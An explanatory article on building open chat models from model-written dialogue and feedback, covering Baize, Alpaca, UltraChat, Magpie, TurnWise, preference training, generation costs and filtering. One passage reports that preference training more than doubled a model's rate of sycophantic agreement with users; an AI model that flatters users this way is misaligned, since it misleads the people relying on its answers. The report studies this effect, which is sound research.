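# Training open chat models on self-generated dialogue and feedback: methods, evaluation and limits

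## What these models are and how the training fits together

An open chat model is a conversational language model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download, though the licence may restrict their use. In 2022 and 2023, academic groups found a cheap way to make one. They had an existing language model write both sides of the training conversations, then trained a downloadable model to imitate them. Some added a second round, in which the new model answered each question several times, another model ranked the answers, and the researchers trained the new model further on the best one. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2023) used both rounds in *Baize*, and collected their first 111,500 dialogues for about $100 in OpenAI fees.

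### From predicting text to answering

Every chat model starts as a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. Its developers run it over a huge amount of text and adjust its weights so that it gives a high probability to whichever token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. To produce text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Nothing in this procedure marks a question as something to answer. A base model may continue a question with more questions, which is a reasonable prediction because questions often follow one another in ordinary writing, as on an exam paper.

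In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) measured how poorly a base model follows instructions. They gave GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion parameters (weights), written instructions for 119 language tasks, with a hundred cases of each. They scored the output by ROUGE-L, which measures how closely its wording matches a reference answer in the same order. GPT-3 scored 6.8 out of 100. Its output was mostly irrelevant and repetitive, and it did not stop where it should have. The failure to stop probably accounts for some of the low score, since a correct answer followed by paragraphs of filler matches a short reference poorly.

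Yet the same GPT-3 could write a sensible instruction, and often a sensible answer, when its prompt included a few examples. The base model already had much of the ability, but it didn't treat incoming text as a request by default.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further to reproduce given example answers. Developers format each dialogue as a transcript, with markers for who is speaking, and run the same next-token training on it. After enough transcripts, the model becomes likely to follow a user's turn with an assistant's reply of a certain tone and length, and then an end marker. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on some 52,000 machine-written instructions, its score rose from 6.8 to 39.9.

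The result is more surprising because many of those examples were faulty. One of the paper's authors checked 200 of them and judged only 58% of the answers correct. Most of the faulty ones still had the right format or were partly right, and format seems to be a large part of what the model learned from them. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model that runs on the user's own device, still describes SFT in similar terms, as aligning the base model to task formatting, instruction following and reasoning style.

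Training on dialogue improved the model's knowledge only slightly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, Meta's base model LLaMA-13B scored 37.7%, and the 13-billion-parameter version of Baize built on it scored 39.4%.

SFT also cannot show a model that one acceptable answer is better than another. Feedback adds this comparison through a judge, either a person or a model, that scores or ranks several answers to the same prompt. Developers can then fine-tune on the best answer alone, as Xu and colleagues did in self-distillation with feedback (SDF). They can also keep a worse answer to form a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses these pairs to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse.

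In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) isolated what the comparison contributes. They took a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had been through SFT and fine-tuned it further on answers from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B. Its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Then they paired each of those answers with one from a far weaker model, Qwen3 0.6B, and trained the model to prefer the stronger model's answer. The average rose to 72.9. They guess that the model had already been trained on better examples in SFT, so copying the good answers no longer helped, but it could still learn from the contrast with bad ones.

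In ordinary chat the gain can be large. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tülu 3* that their 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.4% after SFT to 33.5% after DPO. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to another model's. Over the same stage, the model's average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 87.2.

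Feedback can also introduce unintended habits. Xu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4, which they used to compare finished models, preferred whichever answer came first in its prompt (position bias) and strongly preferred longer answers (length bias). If a judge with such biases picks the training data, the student can learn them. Unintended habits can also arise without a biased judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled in the preference stage and stayed elevated afterwards. Training on pairs that simply set a large model's answer against a small model's left the rate higher than training on pairs judged by a GPT model.

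### Two meanings of "self-generated"

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. The model that supplies the outputs or judgements is the teacher, and the model being trained is the student. "Self-generated" can mean generated by either one, and researchers don't consistently specify which.

A self-chat (some papers say self-talk) is a dialogue in which language models write both the user's and the assistant's turns. For Baize, Xu and colleagues gave ChatGPT a seed, a question or phrase that sets the topic, and had it write a whole conversation between a human and an assistant. They then trained LLaMA, the student model, to reproduce the transcript, which ChatGPT alone had written.

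In the other sense, the student trains on text it wrote itself. To make the second version of Baize, Xu and colleagues had the already fine-tuned student write four answers to each of a set of questions from Quora. The teacher, ChatGPT, contributed only a ranking of the four answers, and the student trained further on the top one.

A student model trained on a teacher's answers can learn answers it would never have produced itself, along with the teacher's style and mistakes. Training a model on its own answers mostly makes it do more reliably what it already does some of the time, which is sometimes what developers want. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes teaching a model to decline factual questions that it would get wrong. The examples had to come from an earlier version of the same model, because another model would have different gaps in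 its knowledge.

Current recipes also mix the two. In the on-policy distillation that *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes, the student writes the answer and the teacher corrects it by supplying its own probabilities for the next token at each position.

### From Self-Instruct to Baize

Self-Instruct addressed a shortage of human-written instructions, which were expensive to collect and tended to cover the same familiar kinds of task. Wang and colleagues wrote 175 tasks by hand and showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six written by humans and two from its own earlier output, to prompt it to write new ones. GPT-3 then generated matching inputs and answers. A filter removed new instructions whose wording was too close to an existing one. The researchers trained GPT-3 on the remaining 52,445 instructions, so this was self-generation in the strict sense that the same model produced the data and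 was trained on it. The resulting model scored within about a point of an early InstructGPT model that OpenAI had trained with private user data and human annotations. But GPT-3 was available only through OpenAI's API, so nobody could download the trained model.

In *Alpaca* (March 2023), Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues wrote that academics had no easily accessible model that came close to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and they built one. They followed the Self-Instruct procedure but used two different models. Text-davinci-003 generated 52,000 examples for under $500, and the team fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, which Meta had just released to researchers, on those examples in three hours for under $100. The name "self-instruct" remained in use, although the method was now distillation. Five student authors compared the two models blind and preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. The test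 was small and the judges had a stake in the result, but it showed that imitation could produce a model that came close to its teacher on simple requests. Alpaca's answers tended to be shorter than ChatGPT's, as text-davinci-003's were.

Each Alpaca example contained a single request and a single answer, but people usually have longer exchanges with chatbots. Seventeen days after Alpaca's release, LMSYS released *Vicuna* (2023), a model trained on about 70,000 real ChatGPT conversations that users had posted to ShareGPT. Its developers raised the maximum training text length from 512 tokens to 2,048 and computed the training error only on the chatbot's turns, so that the model did not learn to imitate the user. They published the weights but said they had no plan to release the conversations. Lambert and colleagues later excluded these conversations from Tülu 3 because their legal standing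 is doubtful.

That left other researchers without a public collection of multi-turn chat to train on. Xu and colleagues filled this gap by releasing Baize's self-chats, which averaged between three and four turns, along with the model's weights, for research use. The dialogues were also used to fine-tune Falcon-40B-instruct, which led Hugging Face's ranking of open models on 23 June 2023.

| Version | Starting model | Sizes (parameters) | Stage | Training data |
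| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baize v1 | LLaMA | 7B, 13B, 30B | SFT | Short self-chats with seeds from Quora and Stack Overflow, plus Alpaca's examples |
| Baize-Healthcare | LLaMA | 7B | SFT | Self-chats with seeds from Quora and the medical question set MedQuAD |
| Baize v1.5 | LLaMA | 7B, 13B | SFT | Self-chats with longer answers, seeds from Quora and Stack Overflow |
| Baize v2 | Baize v1.5 | 7B, 13B | SDF | The student's own best-ranked answers to Quora questions |

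In v1, ChatGPT wrote each whole conversation in one go, which kept the assistant's turns short. To correct this, v1.5 used a second ChatGPT to write each reply separately. This cost more but made the answers about four times as long for the Quora seeds and twice as long for the seeds from Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions.

### Where the practice stands in 2026

Baize is now outdated. It scored 39.4% on MMLU, while Ettinger and colleagues report 69.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, which is about half Baize's size, and 80.9% for the 32-billion-parameter version. The test settings differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of thirty points. Most of the improvement must come from better base models, since dialogue training did little for LLaMA's score. The way base models are trained has also changed. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning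 in a late phase of base model training, so Olmo 3 has already been trained on the format of a request before SFT begins.

Reliance on model-written data has grown. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues used about 939,000 prompts in SFT, and GPT-4o wrote many of the prompts and answers. Their preference pairs compared the student's own completions with those of other models. Olmo 3 Instruct used more than two million prompts, and its developers replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1. Both recipes end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a stage that Baize lacked. In this stage, the student receives a reward when a check confirms its answer, for example to a mathematics problem, so much of the training no longer depends on a judge's opinion.

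Real users are again a source of prompts. Both projects draw heavily on WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. When Lambert and colleagues left WildChat out of the SFT data for their 8-billion-parameter model, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 12.4% to 7.5%.

Self-chat itself plays a small part in these recipes. Of roughly 260,000 prompts in Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data, 5,000 came from self-talk and another 5,000 from a related method that generates earlier turns for an existing prompt. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, argue that this is too little. They had a judge compare a model's answer at the end of a conversation with the same model's answer to the equivalent single question. A 50% win rate for the conversational answers would mean no loss. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, the rate was 38.9%. Fine-tuning its SFT version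 on 10,000 more synthetic conversations raised the rate from 30.1% to 42.9% but lowered the MMLU score from 66.7 to 61.4. Adding the conversations at the preference stage gave a smaller gain and left MMLU unchanged. Good open models therefore still have the weakness in multi-turn conversation that Vicuna and Baize were meant to fix in 2023, and synthetic dialogue still helps with it.

Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model that Reflection released in November 2026, puts more emphasis on conversation in its training. Its developers started from real WildChat prompts and had a simulated user continue each exchange for between 1 and 32 turns. Such multi-turn conversations make up about a quarter of the SFT tokens in the part of training that shapes the model's conduct. Other examples in the same mixture use answers from older versions of Beam, so the mixture includes data that is self-generated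 in both senses. Beam is open-weight, meaning that its finished weights are public. Ettinger and colleagues describe Olmo 3 as fully open, meaning that its data, code and intermediate versions are public too. This is why so many of the experiments on these methods use Olmo 3.

### The order of the steps

Developers first choose seeds, which determine what the conversations will be about, and have a teacher model turn each seed into a dialogue. They then choose which dialogues to keep and train the base model on them, which produces a student that can converse. The student writes several answers to each of a new set of prompts, a judge ranks the answers, and the developers use the rankings to train the student again. Finally, they compare the finished model with others and test it for factual errors and social bias, either of which may come from the teacher or the base model.

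Licences need checking before any of this work begins. Xu and colleagues consider self-chat free of third-party copyright problems only if the seed dataset is properly licensed. The terms on the teacher's output and the base model's weights apply whatever seeds are used.

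## Generating the dialogues

The user's side of a training dialogue is harder to generate than the assistant's, because developers train chat models to answer questions but rarely to ask them. Researchers have produced the user's side in four main ways. One model can write the whole conversation as a script, or two models can take turns. A chat model can also fill in an empty user turn, or write questions separately for researchers to join into a conversation.

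### One call for the whole conversation

For each Baize dialogue, Xu and colleagues sent a single prompt to gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model. The prompt opens with an instruction to forget any earlier instructions. It then describes a human and an AI assistant taking turns chatting about a topic, and a program inserts the seed as that topic. A label marks each speaker's turns. The human should ask questions about related topics or the earlier conversation, and stop when there are no more questions. The assistant should try not to ask questions. The prompt ends with a short greeting from each side, and ChatGPT continues the transcript.

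The labels let a program split the finished text into turns. The rule against questions from the assistant probably helps keep the two roles distinct, and the stopping rule lets a conversation end when its topic runs out.

About 55,000 seeds from Quora and a similar number from Stack Overflow produced the 111,500 dialogues. Each dialogue cost less than a tenth of a cent. The subject depends on the seeds, and with questions from MedQuAD the same template produced another 46,867 dialogues about medicine.

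One published example starts from a question about a Google Play Store account that isn't working. The assistant suggests checking the internet connection, clearing the app's cache or reinstalling the app. The human asks how to clear the cache, whether this deletes anything, and what to do if it doesn't help. The assistant then recommends reinstalling the app, as it did in its first answer. The conversation is coherent, but each follow-up question only builds on a phrase from an earlier answer. A real user might have mentioned an error message or the model of their phone.

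The answers are also short, averaging 35.9 for the Quora seeds and 36.0 for Stack Overflow (the paper gives no unit, but tokens seem likely).

*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) suggests that scripts produce short answers because they don't benefit from the human feedback OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's replies to users. In a script, the assistant's lines are only part of a document that the model is continuing. The two brief greetings in Baize's template may have shortened the answers further, since a language model tends to continue a text in the style in which it began.

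Ding and colleagues print two dialogues that open with the same question about the benefits and risks of coffee. In the scripted dialogue, ChatGPT's answer is three sentences long. In the other, ChatGPT answers the question directly and lists five benefits, five risks and seven tips. The longer answer is more informative, but some of the extra length is padding, such as a tip to add cinnamon instead of sugar.

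For Baize v1.5, ChatGPT wrote replacement replies one at a time, which raised the average length to 149.6 for Quora and 78.2 for Stack Overflow. If the human's next question in the script stays unchanged, it still responds to the old, short answer and may ask for something the new, longer one already covers.

### Two models taking turns

The mismatch cannot arise if the simulated user reads each answer before replying. Ding and colleagues built UltraChat, a set of about 1.5 million dialogues, this way. They alternated between two instances of ChatGPT, one instructed to behave like a human user and one that answered.

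They reasoned that the opening line determines a dialogue's topic, so they put much of their effort into varying the opening lines. They divided these into three sectors.

The sector on questions about the world began with 30 broad topics that ChatGPT proposed. ChatGPT then listed 30 to 50 subtopics for each topic, wrote ten questions for each subtopic, and wrote ten more based on each of those, for a total of roughly 100,000 to 165,000 questions. A second source was the 10,000 Wikidata entries (people, places, things) that occur most often in Wikipedia articles. For each entry, ChatGPT wrote five general questions, then ten more specific ones and twenty about similar subjects. Ding and colleagues filtered the combined pool and sampled about 500,000 opening lines from it.

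For the sector on creative writing, ChatGPT wrote instructions for 20 types of text. Ding and colleagues then had it rewrite about 80% of these instructions in more detail. For the sector on existing material, which covers tasks such as summarizing and translating, they took 10,000 texts from C4, a large collection of web pages, and had ChatGPT write five instructions for each. They report 500,000 opening lines from this step, but five instructions for each of 10,000 texts would give only 50,000, so one of the figures must be wrong.

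UltraChat's dialogues average 1,467 tokens, against 294 for Baize's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Baize because its average includes 51,942 single exchanges from Alpaca, which lower it. Ding and colleagues counted 210,311 Baize dialogues, exactly the sum of those exchanges and Baize's Quora, Stack Overflow and medical sets.

UltraChat's wording was also more varied, with a lexical diversity score of 74.3 against 67.1 for Baize. But when ChatGPT rated the coherence of the dialogues from 1 to 10, both sets averaged 9.06. Scripts therefore seem to be about as coherent as alternating dialogues, at least by ChatGPT's ratings, and the main benefit of taking turns was longer and more detailed answers.

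### What the extra calls cost

Generating a script of eight 50-token messages in one call takes 400 output tokens. Generating each message in a separate call takes the same output, but each call must also include the conversation so far as input. This adds 50 input tokens for the second message, rising to 350 for the eighth, for a total of 1,400. In general, *n* messages of *L* tokens each need *L* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 extra input tokens, so sixteen 50-token messages would need 6,000. Each call also repeats the instructions, so 100 tokens of instructions add another 700 input tokens over the eight calls compared with a single call.

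Input tokens cost less than output tokens, which narrows the price difference between generating a dialogue as one script and generating it turn by turn. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of ordinary length. At those prices, 111,500 of the eight-message dialogues would cost about $22 as scripts and $38 turn by turn, excluding instructions. Tripling the length of every message would triple both totals, adding more than the switch from scripts to turn-by-turn generation does. A provider's terms may not allow this use.

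Providers also offer prompt caching, which stores the model's intermediate calculations for the start of a prompt. A later request that starts with exactly the same text can reuse them at a lower price. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Prompt Caching 201*, caching makes the work of processing a growing conversation rise linearly instead of quadratically. The price still has a small quadratic part, because providers charge a reduced rate for rereading the stored text on each call.

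Caching does not lower the cost of generating short dialogues. OpenAI requires at least 1,024 tokens of shared text for caching on its models from GPT-5.6 onwards, and Anthropic requires 512 on its newest models. The longest input in the eight-message example is 350 tokens, or 450 with instructions, so both providers charge full price for every call.

Suppose instead that each message has 300 tokens. The extra input is then 8,400 tokens. With Claude Haiku 5.5, storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price and reading it back costs 0.1 times. Caching therefore cuts the bill by a third, to the equivalent of about 5,600 tokens. The saving is limited because the simulated user's and the assistant's prompts start with different instructions, so neither can reuse text stored for the other and the conversation has to be stored twice.

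Caching the instructions can also save money, because they are the same for thousands of dialogues. If they are shorter than the minimum for caching, OpenAI suggests considering whether to lengthen them to that minimum with useful examples. Over ten requests, this saves money if the original instructions are at least 221 tokens long. With enough requests, it saves money for any instructions longer than about 102 tokens. Once the instructions reach the minimum, the dialogue that follows them can also be cached, however short it is.

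### Letting a chat model fill in the user's turn

All the methods described so far need a prompt that describes the user, and most need a seed. *MAGPIE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024; not the Xu who led Baize) needs neither. It relies on the speaker markers in a chat model's training transcripts. The program sends the model only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model continues with the kind of text most likely to come next, which is a user's question. When the model produces an end marker, the program stops it, submits the question in the normal way and saves the answer.

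The method needs control over the model's exact input text, so it suits models with downloadable weights. It worked even for models whose developers had computed the training error only on the assistant's turns. Xu, Jiang and colleagues guess that such models still retain an implicit memory of the questions. That possibility makes it important to check whether the output repeats private training data.

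Magpie is a cheap way to generate training data. Using Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four graphics processors (GPUs), the team generated three million questions in about an hour and a half and the answers in another 50 hours. They estimate that 1,000 examples would cost $0.12 on a rented server, or $1.10 with the 70-billion-parameter version. Baize's dialogues cost about $0.90 per 1,000, though each contained several exchanges.

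To vary the questions, the team sampled tokens randomly and raised the temperature from 1 to as much as 1.25, which made less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. Higher temperatures made the questions much more varied and somewhat harder, but slightly reduced their quality. For the answers, the team always took the most probable token.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues compared Magpie with Self-Instruct. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to generate 100,000 examples with each method and trained the same base model on each set. Against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, the Magpie model had a win rate of 21.3% and the Self-Instruct model had 5.2%. The researchers attribute the gap to Self-Instruct's seed examples, because its new questions stayed close to the patterns of those examples.

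The answers also matter a great deal. When the team kept a filtered set of Magpie questions but had Qwen2-7B-Instruct write the answers, the win rate fell by about a third, from 24.0% to 15.6%. That is a large drop, especially since the team considers Qwen2-7B-Instruct about as capable as the model that wrote the original answers. They nevertheless call it a slight degradation and conclude that Magpie depends little on which model writes the answers.

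Without seeds, the mix of questions also depends on the model. More than half of the questions from the 70-billion-parameter model were requests for information, and few required reasoning. A model trained on 300,000 of the filtered examples solved 47.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, while one trained on OpenHermes 2.5, a public mixture of a million conversations, solved 67.0%. The team then added a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, which described an assistant for mathematics or for programming. The model generated suitable questions for the user's turn, and 150,000 extra examples on mathematics, code and reasoning raised the GSM8K score to 63.1%.

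To extend an exchange into a conversation, the program adds the opening of another user turn after the answer, and the model writes the next question. The smaller model sometimes failed to stay in the user's role. The team reduced this problem with a system prompt that describes a conversation of several rounds with related follow-up questions. Training on these two-turn dialogues raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests, only slightly, from 14.9% to 15.5% for data from the smaller model and from 18.9% to 20.4% for data from the larger one.

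### Stacking separate questions

Graf and colleagues built their TurnWiseData conversations without simulating a live user. They started with real prompts from WildChat and had GPT-4.1 write other things the same user might have asked. These were either paraphrases of the real prompt, as if the user were unhappy with an answer and trying again, or questions on related subjects. They put between one and seven of these before the real prompt and had a model answer each in turn.

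They chose these two patterns after reading more than 200 conversations between people and the Tülu 3 model. In many of them, the user either kept refining one request or explored a subject through follow-up questions. The real prompt goes last because existing datasets often have answers to it, including preference pairs, and these remain usable.

All the questions are generated before any of the answers, so an odd answer cannot affect later questions. The drawback is that the user cannot react to what the assistant wrote, for example by objecting to the second item in a list.

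Graf and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on either 10,000 stacked conversations or an equally large mix of stacked conversations and self-talk. In the self-talk, a model playing the user changed an earlier instruction, asked for clarification or built on something in the last answer. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 32B wrote the assistant's turns for SFT. For DPO, the researchers paired a strong model's answer with a weaker model's.

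Both win rates in the table are for the model's answers at the end of a conversation, and GPT-4 Turbo received only the final question. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit.

| Training | Win rate against own single-turn answers | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | IFEval | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT, original | 30.1 | 10.0 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| SFT + 10,000 stacked | 42.9 | 24.1 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
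| SFT + 10,000 mixed | 41.9 | 20.7 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| SFT + 20,000 mixed | 42.7 | 22.2 | 75.6 | 62.7 |
| DPO, no multi-turn data | 35.0 | 37.4 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| DPO + 10,000 stacked | 41.2 | 39.1 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| DPO + 10,000 mixed | 40.9 | 38.7 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
| DPO + 20,000 mixed | 44.2 | 43.4 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

Besides the loss on MMLU, SFT on the stacked conversations lowered the IFEval score by 4.6 points, and SFT on the mix of the same size lowered it by 8.5. DPO largely avoided both losses. Graf and colleagues suspect that SFT makes the student depend more on the quality of the example answers, whereas DPO only needs one answer to be better than the other. They recommend adding such data at the preference stage or using a strong model to write it.

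They also conclude that stacked conversations are better training data than self-talk, but the evidence is weak. On the first measure, the stacked data led by only one point under SFT and 0.3 under DPO, and each result comes from a single run. The 3.4-point lead against GPT-4 Turbo under SFT is more persuasive.

In another experiment, they cut the mixed conversations down to the first user turn and trained on those. Under SFT, this raised the win rate against the model's own single-turn answers from 30.1% to 40.2%, compared with 41.9% for the full conversations and 43.5% for versions with at most two turns. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the single-turn version produced about two-thirds of the gain from the full conversations. Much of the improvement therefore came from having more chat data of any kind, and conversations longer than two turns added little. The single-turn version also lowered IFEval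 to 73.0 and MMLU to 59.7, so the multi-turn format does not explain those losses.

### When the simulated user goes wrong

The best-known failure of alternating models is that the simulated user starts acting like an assistant. Ding and colleagues found that this tended to happen when the simulated user received only the conversation so far. For example, it might respond to advice with more advice when a person would ask a question.

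*SPASM* (2026) proposes a more stable way to generate dialogues and discusses three possible causes of instability. The labels for the two roles may be ambiguous, and chat training makes assistant-like behaviour the default. Each model's output also becomes the other's input, so a small error can grow over later turns.

Roles are most likely to flip in long conversations. In the simulated conversations in *Under the Surface* (2024), they rarely flipped within the first six messages. Conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 across the whole dataset. Part of this difference is inevitable, since a longer conversation has more places for a flip to occur. The flip rate also varied up to tenfold depending on the occupations the models were playing.

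A simple remedy is to remind the model of its role on every turn, as Ding and colleagues did with prompts that described different user personalities. *ISE* (2026), a method for generating data to train computer-using agents, goes further with a rule called "perspective lock", which requires the simulated user to remain someone who provides information about the task.

Chat models learn to write the turns labelled as the assistant's, so another remedy is to swap the labels and present the simulated user's earlier messages as the assistant's. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), models kept to the user's role better with this swap, although Gemma 3 did well without it. The paper also uses filters from earlier research, which prevent a user's message from starting with "I", "You" or "Here" and make the program try again if the message has fewer than 3 or more than 25 words or repeats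 an earlier one.

Developers can also train a model to play the user. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) fine-tuned small models (135 million to about a billion parameters) on both sides of customer conversations. Each training example had a prompt for one role, and only that role's turns counted towards the training error. One model could then generate a whole conversation by switching prompts at every turn.

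Two polite models can run out of things to discuss and keep thanking each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a debate about uniforms in which Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini praised each other's thoughtfulness until they no longer disagreed and only exchanged compliments. In another conversation, the argument gave way to lines such as "A moment of quiet appreciation" and "Stillness shared".

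After generating the dialogues, Ding and colleagues removed excessively polite messages and the replies to them. Ending the conversation before such messages appear avoids generating text that will be discarded. In *LLM Roleplay* (2024), the simulated user has a goal and produces a stop signal once it considers the goal achieved. Baize's template has a looser rule, under which the human stops when there are no more questions. A fixed limit on the number of turns ends conversations in which the signal never comes.

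**The topics are too narrow.** Repeating one prompt thousands of times produces similar conversations, and a seed list from a single website reflects its users' interests. More varied seeds, such as UltraChat's branching questions, broaden the subject matter. Personas, which describe the user to be simulated, change who is asking. *LLM Roleplay* combined each goal with a persona based on social and demographic features, so that the same task could produce different conversations.

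*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the most popular design has a model write every user turn, including the first, from a persona, a goal and the conversation so far. The researchers also tried taking the opening message from a real conversation. In one version, they drew a new persona from a pool each time.

In *LLM-Driven Multi-Turn Task-Oriented Dialogue Synthesis for Realistic Reasoning*, Zhu and Yang (2026) use a separate model to prepare a pool of simulated users in advance, each with a role, an intention and a problem. The model that later plays the user doesn't have to invent these during the conversation.

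Even with a good seed, a conversation can drift, each reply moving slightly away from the subject until the original request is lost. For writing tasks, UltraChat repeatedly reminded the simulated user in its prompt that the purpose was to produce and improve a piece of text. The simulated user in *ISE* also has the original goal in its prompt. After an initial overview, it confirms the agent's last action and makes one new request per turn, which keeps the task moving.

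Zhu and Yang give the simulated user a history before the dialogue starts. The model uses web searches to simulate a series of actions that the user might take, and records each one. It then asks its questions with this record in its prompt, which keeps the topic steady and gives each user different experiences. This takes many more calls than Baize's single prompt. Zhu and Yang were building a test of reasoning, where a few detailed dialogues can justify the extra calls. For a training set of 100,000 conversations, stacked questions protect against drift with fewer calls, provided that the student can learn from users who never respond to its answers.

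## Selecting which dialogues to keep

Dialogues are easy to generate, so developers can discard most of them. They usually run the fastest filters first so that the slower ones have fewer dialogues to process. A typical sequence checks the format and the speakers' roles, removes duplicates, limits length, and then has a model score what remains. If the speakers had a task to complete, a final test can check whether they completed it.

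### Checks that need no judge

Format checks remove text that a program cannot split into proper turns. In *Bootstrapping LLM-based Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents via Self-Talk* (Ulmer, Mansimov and colleagues, 2024), two chat models talked to each other, but each tended to write the whole dialogue instead of one turn. The researchers' program stopped a model as soon as it produced the other speaker's name, then deleted leftover fragments, incomplete sentences and stray code.

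Such rules miss role flips, because advice that appears under the user's label is still well-formed text. Ulmer and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to judge whether each line suited its character. On 50 hand-labelled dialogues, it reached 87% accuracy and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.93. But a classifier that accepted every line would get the same scores if 87% of the lines were in character, so these results don't show that the classifier can detect out-of-character lines.

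Exact duplicates are easy to find, but near-duplicates can be far more common. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* removed only 1.4% of WildChat's 838,000 conversations as exact copies. It then used a search for repeated phrases to remove more than a third of the remaining English conversations, mostly formulaic requests that users had pasted in. Model-written conversations also repeat stock phrases. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), filtering by repeated five-word phrases raised the proportion of distinct phrases in synthetic conversations, though such a filter is almost certain to do this. These filters miss paraphrases, which developers find by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

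*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) excludes conversations of more than ten turns to keep the data focused. This removes some conversations that drift off topic, but it also removes examples of the long conversations that chat models handle badly.

A minimum length for answers can help because SFT usually computes the training error only on the answers. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) sorted examples by the ratio of answer length to prompt length and split them into three groups with equal numbers of tokens. Models learned fastest from the group with the highest ratio, and the ratio predicted usefulness more reliably than three other measures, including how similar the prompt and answer were in meaning. However, the examples were language tasks, some with single-letter answers, and each result came from one run.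 The benefit may be smaller in chat data, where most answers are already long.

### Magpie's filters

Xu, Jiang and colleagues published eight measurements that developers can use to filter dialogues made with Magpie, the method in which a chat model fills in an empty user turn. They are the lengths of the question and the answer, the type of task, the question's quality and difficulty, its distance from the most similar question, and two scores for the answer. The first score is the reward, which is a reward model's prediction of how good people would find the answer. The second is the reward margin, the difference between that reward and the reward for a base model's answer to the same question.

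The main settings for the two datasets were as follows.

| Filter | Data from the 8B model | Data from the 70B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples before filtering | 3 million | 1 million |
| Question quality | Good or excellent | Average or better |
| Question difficulty | Medium or harder | No limit |
| Distance from nearest question | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| Reward | No limit | Above −12 |
| Reward margin | Above 0 | No limit |
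| Last step | Keep the 300,000 longest answers | Keep the 300,000 longest answers |

The distance rule removes repeated questions but leaves paraphrases. A minimum reward removes refusals and repetitive answers. The margin instead requires an answer to improve on what a base model can already produce.

For the 70B data, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.2% to 29.5%, with 300,000 examples in both cases. Training on all one million unfiltered examples gave only 23.9%. For the 8B data, filtering raised the win rate from 21.7% to 24.0%, but the score on Arena-Hard fell slightly.

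The last step favours long answers, which probably explains some of the larger gain. Xu, Jiang and colleagues also tried a stricter setting for the 70B data that left only 338,000 examples before the length step, so that step could do little. The win rate was 26.5%, three points below the main setting. But both settings scored about 25% on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers. Training on the unfiltered data gave 21.7% on this measure, so filtering did more than make the answers longer.

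### Scores from a judge

A judge model can detect vague questions, irrelevant answers and other faults that simple rules miss, but it also misses many. In *DKL* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rated question-and-answer pairs about two books on a scale of 1 to 10, and the researchers kept only those rated 10. This discarded 26% of the pairs for one book and 32% for the other, but it removed only about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as ill-formed.

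A small judge model may be enough to catch some faults. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) used one with 3.8 billion parameters to filter data for training a base model, keeping pairs that scored at least 4 out of 5. The judge also removed answers that the source document did not support. Self-chats usually have no source document, so a judge has to detect false statements using what it learned in training.

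How much of a dialogue the judge reads also matters. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) applied Magpie's ratings to two large public SFT collections, Tülu 3's and SmolTalk. Magpie's prompts assessed only the first exchange, so they rewrote the prompts to cover the whole conversation. They found that an unclear opening question often became clear in a later turn and still led to good answers. A filter on the opening question alone would discard these conversations.

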